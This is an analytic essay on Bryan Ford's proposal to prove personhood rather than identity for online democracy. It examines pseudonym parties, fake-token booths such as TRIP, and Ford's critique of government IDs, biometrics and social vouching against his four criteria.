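# Bryan Ford's "Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy": comparing proofs of personhood

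## Ford's case for proving personhood instead of identity

Bryan Ford's *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) is a preprint about how to hold online votes in which every person can have exactly one vote. The usual approach is to establish each voter's digital identity, from a passport, an iris scan or a verified account, and then remove duplicates. Ford thinks this is the wrong place to start, because the organisers need only a proof of personhood, a procedure that shows that a participant is a real human being and counts them once, without necessarily showing who they are.

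The problem is older than today's bots. In November 1999, MIT students rigged a poll on the technology news site Slashdot by stuffing the ballot box, and a Doonesbury poll was rigged the same way in 2006 (Ford and Strauss, 2008, *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*). Many sites tried to prevent this by tying each voter to an internet address. But MIT had a block of 2^24 addresses, almost 17 million, left over from the early internet, and most were unused. Meanwhile, ordinary users who shared an address through their provider might find that a stranger had already used their vote. When one person or organisation poses as many participants to gain many votes or shares, computer scientists call it a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities.

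Ford's remedy relies on digital tokens, which are pieces of data that a holder can present to a website as evidence of some right. His proof-of-personhood tokens, or PoP tokens, are random numbers that expire and have no name attached. A related cryptographic method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a customer could prove to a bar that she is old enough to drink without giving her name or date of birth. Similar cryptography lets a voter prove that she holds one of this year's tokens, and has not yet used it in this vote, without showing which token is hers.

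### From banning trolls to counting voters

Ford leads the Decentralized and Distributed Systems laboratory at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. He first described the idea of proving personhood instead of identity in a September 2006 note, *Sybil Parties*. Once a year, people would gather in their own neighbourhoods, and everyone who came would get one anonymous account and a mark in indelible ink. Nobody would have to show identification or meet an age or citizenship requirement. A March 2007 draft, *Pseudonym Parties*, gave the gatherings their lasting name.

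Ford and Jacob Strauss (2008) blame bad behaviour online on disposable accounts rather than on anonymity, the usual explanation, because a banned user can simply open another account. They compare a well-run website to a masked ball that admits no latecomers. The hosts can throw out a rude guest without unmasking him, and he cannot change costume and come back in. Friedman and Resnick (2001) had already studied the same problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* and found that communities can still cooperate if newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with poor treatment at first. In *Let's verify real people, not real names*, Ford (2015) used the argument about disposable accounts against Facebook's real-name policy. He wrote that most of an abuser's power comes from having many pseudonyms, so a site gains protection from verifying that each real person controls only one account, and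 little more from requiring real names.

Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2017), a group at EPFL that included Ford, introduced the term "proof of personhood" in *Proof-of-Personhood*. They wanted a cryptocurrency in which every participant had the same chance of creating new coins, and they gave each token an expiry date.

By 2020 the purpose had changed again, this time to democracy, which needs a higher standard. A democracy has to care a great deal whether somebody paid a user to turn up and collect a token, while a website that wants to keep out spammers has little reason to. In 2008 Ford and Strauss left open whether organisers could, or even should, stop a rich person from paying people to attend, but the 2020 preprint requires protection against bribery.

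### The argument and its weak points

Ford does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Online communities need to govern themselves, by the rule of one person, one vote.
2. The attributes that distinguish people, such as name, nationality and wealth, should make no difference to an equal vote.
3. Any credential built on such attributes can be lost, stolen, bought or used under duress.
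4. So digital identity is neither necessary nor sufficient for digital democracy, and personhood has to come first.

Ford argues for self-government by ruling out the alternatives. Most governments do not want to run online life, and their authority ends at national borders, which online communities cross. Technology companies answer to no electorate. The volunteers who moderate Wikipedia and Reddit may mean well, but they selected themselves. These points, even if true, do not show that giving each person one vote would work better. A community of encyclopaedia editors might reasonably give more say to the people who have written the encyclopaedia. In the slides for *Democratic Voting in DAOs* (2026), Ford cites the political theorist Robert Dahl's five requirements for democracy: effective participation, voting equality, enlightened understanding, control of the agenda and inclusiveness.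 Counting persons bears directly on voting equality and inclusiveness but does much less for the other three. Ford's argument can, however, rest on the weaker premise that any community that wants one person, one vote, for whatever reason, needs some way to count persons.

The claim about attributes is harder to defend. It is plausible that a doctorate or a large bank balance should not give someone a second vote, but attributes such as residence, membership, age and citizenship decide who may vote at all. A town council's voters live in the town, a union's voters belong to the union, and a national electorate consists mostly of adult citizens. Ford opens his paper by asking who is a legitimate member of an online constituency, and personhood answers that question only where the constituency is everybody. Ford and Strauss write that their parties would cost less than an election because nobody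 has to verify eligibility, as "by definition anyone who shows up is eligible." That rule suits a worldwide forum, but in a vote on a town's school budget it would let a coachload of visitors, all real people, swing the result.

A town could partly solve this problem by asking each voter for a PoP token, to ensure that she votes only once, and a separate proof that she lives there. Ford concedes that a digital wallet can protect privacy when the voter has to prove only a yes-or-no fact, and residence in the town is such a fact. But somebody would have to check her address before issuing the second proof, which brings back the problems of forged and lost documents that Ford wanted to avoid. Votes with a restricted electorate therefore still need some identity checking.

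One objection to the third premise is that thieves can steal PoP tokens too. Ford accepts that tokens and devices can be lost, stolen, sold or forged just as paper documents can, but he argues that a PoP token is easier to replace. Replacing a passport generally requires other documents, which is a problem for someone who has lost those as well. Someone who loses a PoP token can get a new one by attending the next event, and Ford wants this to work even for a person who has lost every document, every possession and their memory. The token also expires, so a thief holds the stolen vote only until the next event. After a theft at a random moment, the victim loses about six months of voting on average if events are yearly, or about two weeks if they are monthly. More frequent events reduce the damage but take more of everyone's time.

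Expiry does not prevent buying or duress, however, because a buyer can pay again each time. Something close to this happened in Idena, a network whose members proved they were human by solving puzzles in synchronised online sessions. In the 2026 slides, Ford reports that the puzzles seemed to work against automated abuse, but that between 2019 and 2022 the network was increasingly dominated by pools of accounts whose operators paid real people to act as "puppets". Regular renewal helps against loss and theft, but Ford needs a separate defence against bribery, and proposes decoy tokens that a voter can hand to the briber.

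The conclusion that identity is neither sufficient nor necessary makes two claims that need different support. Identity is not sufficient if people can hold several identities or lose the one they have, and the evidence for this is good. As Ford and Strauss point out, some people own several credit cards, phone numbers and even passports, while others own none. The claim that identity is not necessary is true only if some workable method counts people without identifying them, which criticism of passports cannot establish. That claim depends on whether pseudonym parties work. These are in-person events at which each attendee receives exactly one anonymous token.

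### The four criteria

To compare methods, Ford sets four goals that a proof of personhood should meet.

| Criterion | What Ford requires | One thing it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Any real human being can take part, regardless of nationality, wealth, race, gender, connections, education or expertise | A citizenship test, which shuts out stateless people and many refugees |
| Equality | All participants have equal basic power in democratic decisions, and nobody can feasibly buy more | One vote per phone number, since money buys more numbers |
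| Security | Nobody can misuse another person's devices or credentials, only real people take part, each has only one vote, and the system survives individual failures | A single official whose corruption could let in fake voters |
| Privacy | Each person can communicate, associate and express their true intent freely, without duress, coercion or bribery | Almost all current electronic voting, which cannot protect a voter under pressure |

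Ford's idea of privacy includes coercion resistance as well as keeping names secret. In a coercion-resistant system, people who are bribed or threatened can still vote freely, because nobody can check whether they obeyed. A system that hid every voter's name would still fail if a voter could show a buyer how she voted. The criteria overlap, since a person who obtains two votes breaks both equality and security. They are also Ford's own, and he acknowledges that his analysis is subjective and in a sense unfair, because he holds other people's systems to goals that their designers may never have had.

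### Equality, tested on proof of work and proof of stake

The equality criterion is easiest to see at work on cryptocurrencies, whose designers had to deal with fake accounts early. Bitcoin keeps its record of payments on many computers with no central authority, and in principle anyone may join. If every account had an equal say over the next entry in the record, one person could open a million accounts and take over. Bitcoin's answer is proof of work. Participants known as miners race to solve mathematical puzzles that take a great deal of computation to solve and very little to check, and a miner's chance of adding the next entry, and collecting the reward, is proportional to the computation spent. (Ford calls this a zero-knowledge technique, which is loose: the miner publishes the solution for everyone to check.)

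Proof of stake replaces computation with money. Participants lock up some of the cryptocurrency they own and receive influence in proportion to the amount, which saves most of the electricity. Ford groups both under "proof of investment", and the same formula describes them. If participant *i* puts in resources *r_i*, that participant's share of influence is

*r_i* / (*r_1* + *r_2* + … + *r_n*).

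Suppose that 99 people invest one unit each and a hundredth person invests 99 units. The hundredth person has half of the influence (99/198), whereas one person, one vote would give them 1/100. If that person splits the 99 units among a thousand fake accounts, the accounts' combined share is still one half. Proof of investment resists Sybil attacks so well because the number of accounts makes no difference. The number of people makes no difference either, so Ford says that these schemes come much closer to "one dollar, one vote".

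Borge and colleagues add that proof of stake makes the rich richer, because they mint new coins faster. But if everybody stakes everything they own and rewards are strictly proportional, all holdings grow at the same rate and each holder's share stays the same. The rich pull ahead when poorer holders have to spend their coins or cannot afford to lock them up. Proof of work leads to concentration more directly. Bitcoin's founding ideal was "one CPU one vote", but specialised hardware and cheap electricity put most mining in the hands of a few firms, and an ordinary person who tries it now will probably lose money. Ford therefore doubts that proof of work is even inclusive. Both mechanisms fail the test of equality even if concentration never gets worse, because money can buy influence from the start.

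Ford rates the security of proof of investment as good because Bitcoin and similar systems have generally withstood attack. But his definition of security requires that each person have only one vote, which no proof of investment can ensure. He seems to be rating the safety of the ledger rather than security as he defined it.

### Who is left out of "any real human person"

Ford's wording on inclusion varies more than the table suggests. In his list of goals, "any real human person" should be able to take part. In his introduction, the requirement covers "nearly every living, able-bodied person wishing to participate". Elsewhere he writes that only death or "permanent incapacitation" should end anyone's digital personhood, and he explains in passing that a person incapacitated in this way is "unable to contribute to society".

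These descriptions imply different electorates. Taken literally, "able-bodied" excludes wheelchair users. "Permanent incapacitation" might mean a coma, advanced dementia or paralysis, and Ford does not say which, although a paralysed person may still follow politics closely. The remark about contributing to society is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because it ties the vote to usefulness, while Ford lists achievements among the attributes that should not matter.

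These few loose phrases fit the method, though it would be unfair to treat them as a considered theory of who should vote. Under the 2006 note, a person only had to be alive, able to show up and able to follow the procedure. Two years later, Ford and Strauss listed people who are sick or immobile on the day as an open question. In 2020 Ford names lack of mobility as an exclusion risk, along with imprisonment and life under a surveillance state, but gives most of his attention to people who have to work during the event. He suggests that they could participate as absentees by registering beforehand and accepting location tracking, backed by witnesses, to prove that they were not collecting a token somewhere else. The same arrangement could serve a hospital patient, with some loss of privacy, though Ford does not propose this use.

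Ford is stricter with the alternatives than with his in-person method. He objects to CAPTCHAs, the text and picture puzzles that websites use to block bots, partly because they exclude people with disabilities, and to fingerprint systems because manual labour wears fingerprints away. By the same standard, a method that requires people to reach a particular place by a particular time needs a detailed plan for those who cannot. The 2026 slides drop "able-bodied" and describe the goal as "open to all real people, not to bots", but the in-person method Ford describes there still gives tokens only to people who enter before the door closes.

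## Pseudonym parties: one token for each body present

A pseudonym party relies on the fact that each person has one body, which can be in only one place at a time. For an event with up to a few hundred people, Ford proposes this procedure:

1. Attendees gather in an enclosed space, such as a hall or a cordoned-off part of a park, before an announced deadline.
2. At the deadline the organisers close the entrances, and nobody else may come in.
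3. Attendees file out one at a time. Each shows a QR code on her phone, and an organiser scans one code per person while a screen displays the list so far and a running count.
4. The organisers publish the final list of tokens, and anyone can compare its length with the number of people who came out.

Because nobody can re-enter, the organisers can stop people collecting twice without recognising anyone. They need no names or fingerprints, and Ford suggests that attendees could even wear masks, as at a Venetian carnival. The phone keeps a secret key matching the scanned code, so someone who photographs the code cannot use the token.

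### Checking the count

Suppose 120 people attend and a corrupt organiser publishes a list of 150 tokens, keeping the extra 30 for himself. He now has a fifth of the votes. The tokens are random numbers, so nobody can tell from the list which 30 are extra. But anyone who counts the people coming out, in person or on video, will get 120. The organiser could hide the discrepancy by replacing 30 attendees' tokens with his own, but those attendees could see that theirs were missing.

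The check gets harder as the event grows. With a dozen attendees, everyone can watch every scan, and Ford suggests that they all sign the list digitally as witnesses, or refuse to sign if it is wrong. With 120, few people will bother to count, but one patient person with a camera can do it. If 12,000 people leave through twenty exits, nobody can see the whole event. Volunteers have to film each line, guards have to watch the barriers, and somebody has to add up the counts. If those counts are reliable only to within 1%, an organiser can add 120 tokens without arousing suspicion.

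Ford says less about what should happen after somebody notices the fraud. At a small event, attendees can complain and go to a different party next time. Meanwhile, the 30 extra tokens still work, and a website that cannot distinguish them from the other 120 has to accept or reject the whole list. Rejecting it takes the vote away from 120 honest people until the organisers hold another party. A saboteur could pad the list to stop a neighbourhood from voting.

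Ford's laboratory held pseudonym parties in Hamburg in 2016 and Lausanne in 2017. The first was at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large annual hackers' conference. According to the event page, 33C3 Public Wiki's *PoParty* (2016), it was scheduled for one hour on the afternoon of 29 December. One team member recalled that about 30 people took part and used their tokens to vote conference talks up or down. Everyone in a group that small can watch the scanning, so the event could not test the methods for larger crowds. Encointer, a community-currency project, has since held small simultaneous meetings based on a related plan, but Ford's procedure for hundreds or thousands of people appears to be untested.

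### Many sites at once

If two towns held their parties an hour apart, a fast driver could attend both. Ford therefore wants all the sites in a federation to close their doors at the same moment. This works well within one country but is harder across distant time zones, since noon in Lausanne is 3 a.m. in California.

One of Ford's solutions is to change the deadline's time of day from one event to the next, so that everybody occasionally gets a convenient time. He expects most people to attend only some of the events. But tokens expire at the next event, so the makeup of the electorate would depend on the time of the latest one. After a party at noon in Lausanne, Europeans would hold more than their share of the tokens and Californians less than theirs, and whoever chose the date of a worldwide vote could take advantage of that.

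Ford's fallback is to divide the world into three federations of about eight time zones each, with separate deadlines. He accepts that "a few determined people" near the borders would then collect two tokens. But there might be more than a few, because if the deadlines were eight hours apart, people far from any border could attend one party and fly to another, and a rich organisation could pay for their tickets. That would conflict with his rule that nobody can feasibly buy more voting power.

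A federation also has to trust organisers whom most of its members will never meet. A corrupt group might inflate its attendance, or invent an entire event and publish faked video of it. The temptation grows with the value of the tokens, especially if they bring in money as well as votes. Ford proposes that the federation secretly pick witnesses at random from volunteers, pay them modestly, and send each to a randomly chosen site other than the one they normally attend. The witnesses keep their role secret until the event is over, then publish their own recordings and say whether the organisers ran it properly. Organisers who wanted to cheat would have to bribe or threaten almost every stranger who turned up.

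The lottery needs many witnesses who are willing to travel. If it assigned them to sites independently, an average of three per site would still leave about one site in twenty with none (*e*^−3 ≈ 0.05). That coverage is probably enough to deter organisers from cheating, because they do not know whether a witness is coming. It is less clear what happens when a lone witness reports an empty field and the organisers produce an hour of convincing video. Ford expects somebody to investigate such conflicts, but he does not say who would have the authority to settle them.

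### One tag for each website

The published list would be of little use if people had to reveal their token every time they used it, because websites could combine their records and track them. Ford proposes that the holder's digital wallet give each site a different tag. He mentions linkable ring signatures, which are digital signatures that prove the signer belongs to a group without showing which member signed, but reveal when the same member signs twice.

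In one common construction, the token's secret is a number *x*, and the website's name determines another number *h*. The wallet computes the tag

*t* = *h*^*x*

in a form of arithmetic in which this calculation is easy but nobody can work backwards from *t* to *x*. It sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that *x* belongs to some token on the published list. If the same person tries to open a second account on the site, *h* and *x* are the same as before, so the tag is too, and the site can refuse. On another site *h* is different, and nobody but the holder can tell that the two tags are related. The visitor is hidden among everyone on the list, so a federation gives much better cover than a single party of twelve.

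Ford suggests several uses for these tags:

- Sites could drop CAPTCHAs for people with tokens. A spammer can solve a picture puzzle in seconds, but would have to wait until the next party for another token.
- Social networks could count likes and followers by real people, while still allowing bots and multiple accounts.
- An online community could hold votes, or fill a jury by drawing tokens at random from the published list. The wallets of those chosen would alert them.
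- A cryptocurrency could pay every token holder an equal basic income.

Privacy depends partly on what the site computes *h* from. Suppose a woman has a professional account and a hobby account on the same social network. With one tag per site, the network would learn that both are hers. If it computed *h* from each post instead, it could link the accounts only if she liked the same post with both. Pseudonym parties were originally meant to keep out abusers, but token expiry limits how well tags can do this. A site can ban a tag, but the banned user gets a new token and tag at the next party.

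### People who cannot come

Ford thinks that missing a party is not fundamentally worse than missing an ordinary election. But if parties are yearly and the community votes every month, someone who is ill on the day of the party loses twelve votes, rather than the one they would lose by missing an election. Ford points out that delegation would reduce the harm. If people can lend their votes to someone they trust, a respected member with 500 borrowed votes who misses a party only drops from 501 votes to 500. An ordinary member with no borrowed votes would still drop from one to zero.

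Bad weather makes it harder for everyone to attend at once. For yearly events Ford favours spring or autumn, since one hemisphere's summer is the other's winter, and for more frequent ones he suggests large open-sided shelters. Low turnout also increases the effect of fraud. If rain keeps half of the 120 people at home, the organiser's 30 extra tokens make up a third of the vote instead of a fifth.

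To accommodate shift workers, Ford would vary the dates and times of the parties. If tokens brought in a basic income, employees could ask their employers to compensate them for any income they missed. Alternatively, shift workers could take part as absentees, with location tracking and eyewitnesses.

This option has more drawbacks than the brief loss of privacy that Ford mentions. A tracker shows only where the device is, and a colleague could be carrying it, so the scheme depends on the eyewitnesses. Allowing absentees also makes the headcount a less reliable check for extra tokens. The organiser with 120 attendees and 150 tokens could claim that the other 30 people were at work, and the attendees would have no easy way to check.

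Ford says it is hard to imagine any method that could guarantee a free vote to prisoners, who are under constant surveillance. A prison could hold its own party, and its inmates would be easy to count, but the guards would control the doors and the cameras. People who cannot leave home because of illness or disability could use the absentee scheme, with the same drawbacks. Otherwise, organisers would have to send witnesses to each of their homes at the deadline.

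### Hired attendees and fake tokens

A rich buyer could pay 40 people to attend a party and hand over their tokens. The headcount would be correct and every token would belong to a real person, so the organisers would see nothing wrong. Ford doubts that anyone could detect such deals without mass surveillance, particularly if the buyer pays anonymously from abroad. He tries instead to make sure people who take a bribe "need not 'stay bought'".

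The idea comes from research on online elections by the cryptographers Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson. Instead of scanning a code at the exit, the organiser gives each attendee a single-use ticket. The attendee leaves her phone at a desk, goes into a curtained booth and puts the ticket into a machine, which prints one real token and several fake ones. She knows that the first is real and can mark the papers to remember which it is, but nobody else can tell them apart. She can then sell a fake token and use the real one in private. The system quietly discards any vote the buyer casts with the fake.

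Fake tokens make buying votes inefficient but not impossible, because some people will still sell the real one. If a buyer pays $20 per token and one seller in ten hands over the real one, each vote that counts costs $200. Sellers who print and sell several fakes raise that cost further.

Some voters are in more danger than those who are bribed. An abusive partner, for example, might wait outside the booth and search the victim as she leaves. Ford would let her use her real token inside the booth to delegate her vote to a political party or a trusted friend, then discard the token and leave with only fakes. She could not vote on individual questions until the next pseudonym party, but her choice of delegate would count. The booth cannot protect a victim whose partner keeps her at home, or a worker whose employer puts known opponents on duty that afternoon.

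### TRIP and the study in a Boston park

In 2020 Ford described the booth as work in progress. His group has since built one, though for ordinary elections. *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which voters register in person once every several elections and then vote online. TRIP is the registration part of a voting system called Votegral, and it issues paper credentials that play the same role as Ford's tokens.

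The main technical problem is a dishonest machine. It could give every voter nothing but fakes and keep the real credentials for whoever controls it. The voter therefore needs evidence that her credential is real, but she must not be able to pass that evidence on to a buyer. TRIP solves this with the order of the steps:

- For a real credential, the voter scans her check-in ticket, and the machine prints a symbol and a first code. She then picks an envelope with the same symbol and scans the random number on it, and the machine prints two more codes.
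- For a fake credential, she scans an envelope first, and the machine prints everything at once.

The codes record a zero-knowledge proof that the credential is real, and the number on the envelope is the challenge the machine must answer. A machine that has to commit itself before it receives the number can answer correctly only if the credential is real, but one that receives the number first can prepare a correct-looking answer for a fake credential. The finished papers look the same in both cases, so only the person who watched the printing knows which credentials are real.

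The group refined the design in stages. Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2022) tried it on 41 doctoral students in *TRIP*, an earlier version of *E-Vote Your Conscience*, and 42.5% of the students graded its usability B or better. For the main study, reported in *E-Vote Your Conscience*, Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 people aged 19 to 83 in a suburban park in Boston and paid them $20 each to register and vote in a mock election. They divided the participants into five groups of 30, one of which saw only real credentials while the other four also learned about fake ones. Two of those four groups used a machine that secretly cheated, and one of the two had watched a video that warned about hacked machines.

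| What Merino and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Understood what fake credentials are for | 96% of 120 |
| Created their credentials without help | 95% of 150 |
| Also activated them on a phone without help | 87% of 150 |
| Also voted with the real credential | 83% of 150 |
| Reported the cheating machine, without a warning | 10% of 30 |
| Reported the cheating machine, after a warning | 47% of 30 |

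These are good results for an unfamiliar procedure. In earlier studies of two other coercion-resistant systems, which voters use at a polling place, only 50% and 60% of participants succeeded. But an internal document from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends a 98% success rate for voting systems. Some of the errors in Boston were also serious. Of the 92 people who chose to create a fake credential, nine failed to vote with the real one. One had thrown it away. The other eight had marked their papers clearly and still used the wrong one, though a few may have done so deliberately, treating the researcher as the coercer.

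In a real election these voters would never find out, because a system that warned them would also warn a vote buyer. In the survey afterwards, 53% of those who had learned about fake credentials said they would create them in real life. If 53% of voters did so and one in ten of them made this mistake, about 5% of all voters would lose their vote without knowing it. Fake credentials are therefore worthwhile only if they protect more votes than they lose, including by deterring bribes and threats. The survey shows that coercion is not rare, since 26% of the 150 participants said they or someone they knew had experienced coercion or vote buying, most often by a family member. But it did not measure how many votes are affected in a typical election. Everyone voted within minutes of registering, so the study did not test whether people would remember months later which paper was real.

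Even a low rate of reporting can expose a cheating machine, because the machine has to get past many voters in a row. If each voter has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting the cheating, the chance that it gets past 50 of them is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But this assumes officials act on the first report. The voter cannot prove what she saw, since the papers look the same either way. In the survey, about 8% of people who had used an honest machine also said they had noticed something odd.

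The system is fast enough for real elections. The equipment adds at most 19.7 seconds to each registration, and Merino and colleagues counted a million simulated ballots in about 14 hours on one large server. They estimate that Civitas, an earlier system with fake credentials, would need 1,768 years. *Votegral* (Merino, 2025), a doctoral thesis that Ford supervised, also develops the option of delegating a vote inside the booth. The system publishes how many people used this option, which indicates how many voters did not feel safe leaving with a real credential.

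TRIP is good evidence that ordinary people can use the kind of booth Ford had in mind, but it doesn't show that a pseudonym party can count people, because TRIP leaves that job to the state. An official checks each voter's identity at the door, and the system assumes that the electoral roll is correct. It also catches impostors by notifying each voter that somebody has registered in her name. A pseudonym party has no roll and no addresses for sending such notices. It could borrow TRIP's practice of publishing one record per person, however many fake credentials she prints, so that fakes wouldn't inflate the headcount. Merino and colleagues suggest combining the two systems as future work.

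Queues would be a problem too. TRIP's voters can register on any convenient day, while everyone at a party needs the booth on the same afternoon, after the doors have closed. If each person takes three minutes, 120 people would keep a single booth busy for six hours, and a party of 12,000 would need 300 booths to finish in two hours. Attendees would also have to hand in their phones first, and only 59% of the participants in Boston said they would be willing to lock up their devices.

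## Why Ford rejects identity documents, biometrics and social vouching

A pseudonym party asks a lot of its attendees, who have to reach a hall by a deadline and then queue for a booth. Showing a passport or looking into an iris scanner would be much easier. Ford still prefers the party because, in his view, each of the alternatives fails at least one of his four criteria. He rates seven approaches:

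| Approach | Inclusive | Equal | Secure | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government identity | no | doubtful | doubtful | no |
| Biometric identity | doubtful | yes | doubtful | no |
| Self-sovereign identity | doubtful | doubtful | yes | no |
| Proof of investment | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Social trust networks | no | doubtful | no | no |
| Threshold verification | doubtful | no | doubtful | doubtful |
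| Pseudonym parties | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Self-sovereign identity lets people keep signed facts about themselves, such as a date of birth or a degree, in a digital wallet and choose which to show. Social trust networks rely on people vouching for each other. Threshold verification accepts an account once it has passed enough checks or received enough vouches.

### The scoring rule

A "yes" means Ford is confident a well-designed system of that type could meet the criterion, even if no current system does. A "no" means he sees a fundamental obstacle, which designers could remove only by turning the method into a different one. He intends this rule to be generous because he is judging other people's systems by his own goals.

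The ratings therefore depend heavily on which problems Ford considers fixable. But that can't explain why he gives proof of investment a "yes" for inclusion, despite his doubts about proof of work. He defines inclusion as participation regardless of wealth, so the rating should be "no", because a person with nothing to invest can't take part in any such scheme.

Pseudonym parties benefit most from the rule. In 2020 the booth that prints fake tokens did not exist, and the plan for absentees was only a paragraph long, but Ford expected good designs to follow. If adding a booth counts as good design for a party, it should count for other methods too. TRIP already has people use such a booth after an ordinary identity check. Coercion is therefore not a fundamental obstacle for government identity, and only the identity check itself can justify the "no" for privacy.

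### Papers that rest on other papers

A passport office identifies people from earlier documents, such as a birth certificate or an expired passport. Ford points out that a fraudster can start with a name from a gravestone and a forged certificate, and then needs to fool, bribe or blackmail only one official. The office can't turn away everyone without papers, because honest people lose theirs in fires and wars. It has to offer them a route that relies largely on their word, and fraudsters can use it too. Even a genuine record doesn't show that the person has no other record.

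Stricter checks would help, but Ford thinks they would sacrifice too much privacy and inclusion. He imagines an "identity inquisition committee" of several officials whom every applicant would have to convince. Bribing a whole committee is harder than bribing a clerk, but the questioning would be more intrusive and would shut out more people who already struggle to prove who they are, including undocumented migrants, homeless people, refugees and the stateless.

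This argument shows that people can obtain second identities, but Ford doesn't estimate how many do. The number matters because he tolerates some duplicates in his own system. If one voter in 10,000 had a second identity, a million voters would cast 100 extra votes. A party organiser could add 10,000 by padding a headcount that is accurate only to 1%. Ford's argument about inclusion is stronger, because a method that requires papers excludes people without them, even if every clerk is honest.

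Ford also argues that proving an identity is official or unique requires revealing a name, birth date or identity number. But Cerezo Sánchez (2019), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity*, had already proposed using national identity cards and electronic passports for anonymous authentication, to limit how many machines one person could run on a cryptocurrency network. The chip in an electronic passport holds data that the government has digitally signed. In principle, a wallet can prove that the signature is valid without showing the data, and compute a tag for each website much as it would from a PoP token.

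Such a scheme would hide the holder from websites but not necessarily from the state. If the wallet computes the tag only from data the government also has, the government can compute it too and recognise her. Still, "doubtful" seems a fairer rating for privacy than "no". A person with two passports could also get two tags.

### A billion comparisons

Biometric systems identify people by their bodies, so there is no document to lose. The largest example is Aadhaar, India's identity programme, which has registered more than a billion people using ten fingerprints and two irises each. Ford accepts that it is easy to use at this scale, but he doubts that it can reliably detect whether a newcomer has registered before.

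Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, between the finger on the sensor and the owner's stored print. Deduplication compares each newcomer with everyone already registered. Ford puts the chance that two different people match by mistake at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per comparison. At the better of those rates, a newcomer's iris would falsely match

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10,000 people.

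Ford cites no measurements for these error rates, and an operator can lower them by requiring a closer match, though the system would then miss more real duplicates. But the problem doesn't depend on the exact rate, since a newcomer would still match 100 strangers if the rate were a hundred times lower.

This is why a large system needs several biometrics. Suppose it flags a newcomer as a duplicate only if both irises match, and errors in the two eyes are independent. The chance of a false match falls to 1 in 10 billion per comparison, but with a billion comparisons per newcomer, the system would still flag about one honest newcomer in ten. If it also required a matching fingerprint, with the same error rate as one iris, it would flag about one in a million.

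A higher threshold also makes cheating easier. Ford describes a fraudster who registers an invented person using one or two of his own biometrics and computer-generated data for the rest. The overlap is too small to trigger the alarm but large enough for him to pass a later check of one finger. If somebody notices the matching thumbprints, he can reply that at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a billion-person database should contain 100,000 thumbprints like his. The trick would give him a second vote, which is hard to reconcile with the "yes" that biometrics receive for equality. Ford seems to count it under security, where he worries that a corrupt official or a stolen registration device could create fake people in bulk.

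Injury and ageing may also exclude people from biometric systems. Recording several biometrics helps include someone who has lost a hand, but the system then has less data for checking whether that person has already registered.

Biometrics get a "no" for privacy because of deduplication. A phone can store its owner's fingerprint locally, but a registration system needs a database that it can search with every new scan. A stolen copy of that database stays useful for the victims' lifetimes, because they can't change their irises. Encryption might hide the stored scans, but the system would still have to reveal whether a given iris is already registered, so anyone who could run that search with a good enough picture of a person's eye could find out whether she had signed up. Ford therefore has good reason to call this obstacle fundamental, although the harm depends on who can search the database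 and what else it holds.

### What friends can vouch for

Vouching for people online goes back to PGP, a program for encrypting email. If Alice trusts Bob, and Bob has signed Charlie's encryption key, Alice can be fairly confident that the key is Charlie's. But she doesn't learn whether Charlie has another key under the name Dave, signed by different friends.

Ford thinks that no amount of vouching can close this gap, because people can testify only to what they have seen. A woman's friends can confirm that she is a real person, but they can't confirm that she has no second account, since other friends may have vouched for one without their knowledge.

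Ford adds that it would be wrong to ask friends to vouch that someone has no other identity. People show different sides of themselves to family, colleagues and lovers, and a duty to vouch would turn friends into informers. This objection is weaker, because a vouching system could limit each person to one voting account and let her keep as many other pseudonyms as she liked, as Ford's own tokens do. Her friends still wouldn't know about a second voting account, so the security problem would remain.

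Some researchers instead try to detect fake accounts from the pattern of friendships. An attacker can easily create a thousand accounts and link them to each other, but has to persuade real users to connect with them. The fakes therefore form a dense cluster with few links to everyone else. Algorithms such as SybilRank start with accounts known to be genuine and spread trust along the links for a limited number of steps, so that little trust reaches the cluster.

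A patient attacker can avoid creating a cluster by leaving his thousand fakes unconnected to each other and getting five real users to accept each one. That takes 5,000 acceptances, which Ford considers feasible because many people accept strangers to raise their follower counts. A thousand people with one extra account each would be even harder to spot. The algorithm may also exclude real people, because a remote village whose residents know mostly each other looks like a cluster of fakes on the graph. Graph analysis can still help a social network remove crude bot farms, but an election needs to catch the scattered fakes too.

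### Hired helpers and lucky pairs

BrightID, one of Ford's examples of threshold verification, combines a SybilRank score with online parties where users meet and form connections. One person can attend on Monday under one name and on Tuesday under another, meeting different people each time. Making the verification expire doesn't solve this, because she can renew both accounts in turn.

Computer-generated faces are another threat to online meetings. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a review of the rival methods, thought virtual pseudonym parties might be feasible as long as fake video looked slightly wrong to human viewers. Ford expected fake video to look right soon.

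Three projects stop people from verifying one account after another by making everyone verify at the same time. Encointer has small groups meet in person, Idena sets puzzles online, and Pseudonym Pairs matches people for video chats. Ford objects that an attacker can hire helpers, and needs fewer of them than there are fake identities. Because people fall ill and miss meetings, Ford assumes that the system requires each identity to attend only half the time. When two fake identities are paired, the attacker can also have them confirm each other without anyone attending.

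A simplified reconstruction shows how the saving grows. With *H* honest identities, *S* fakes and 50% required attendance, the number of people the attacker must hire per round is about

0.5 × *S* × *H* / (*S* + *H*).

The last fraction is the chance that a fake's partner is honest, in which case a real person has to appear. With 9,000 honest identities:

| Fake identities | Share of all identities | People hired per round | Fakes per hired person |
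|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 450 | 2.2 |
| 4,500 | 33% | 1,500 | 3 |
| 9,000 | 50% | 2,250 | 4 |
| 90,000 | 91% | 4,091 | 22 |

If every identity receives a basic income, the attacker with 1,000 fake identities collects 1,000 incomes and pays 450 helpers. He can offer each helper more than one income and spend the remainder on more fakes. He never needs more than 4,500 helpers, however many fakes he adds. Ford writes that the cost stops rising once the attacker controls a third of all identities. In this reconstruction, the cost levels off gradually, and at one third it is only a third of its maximum.

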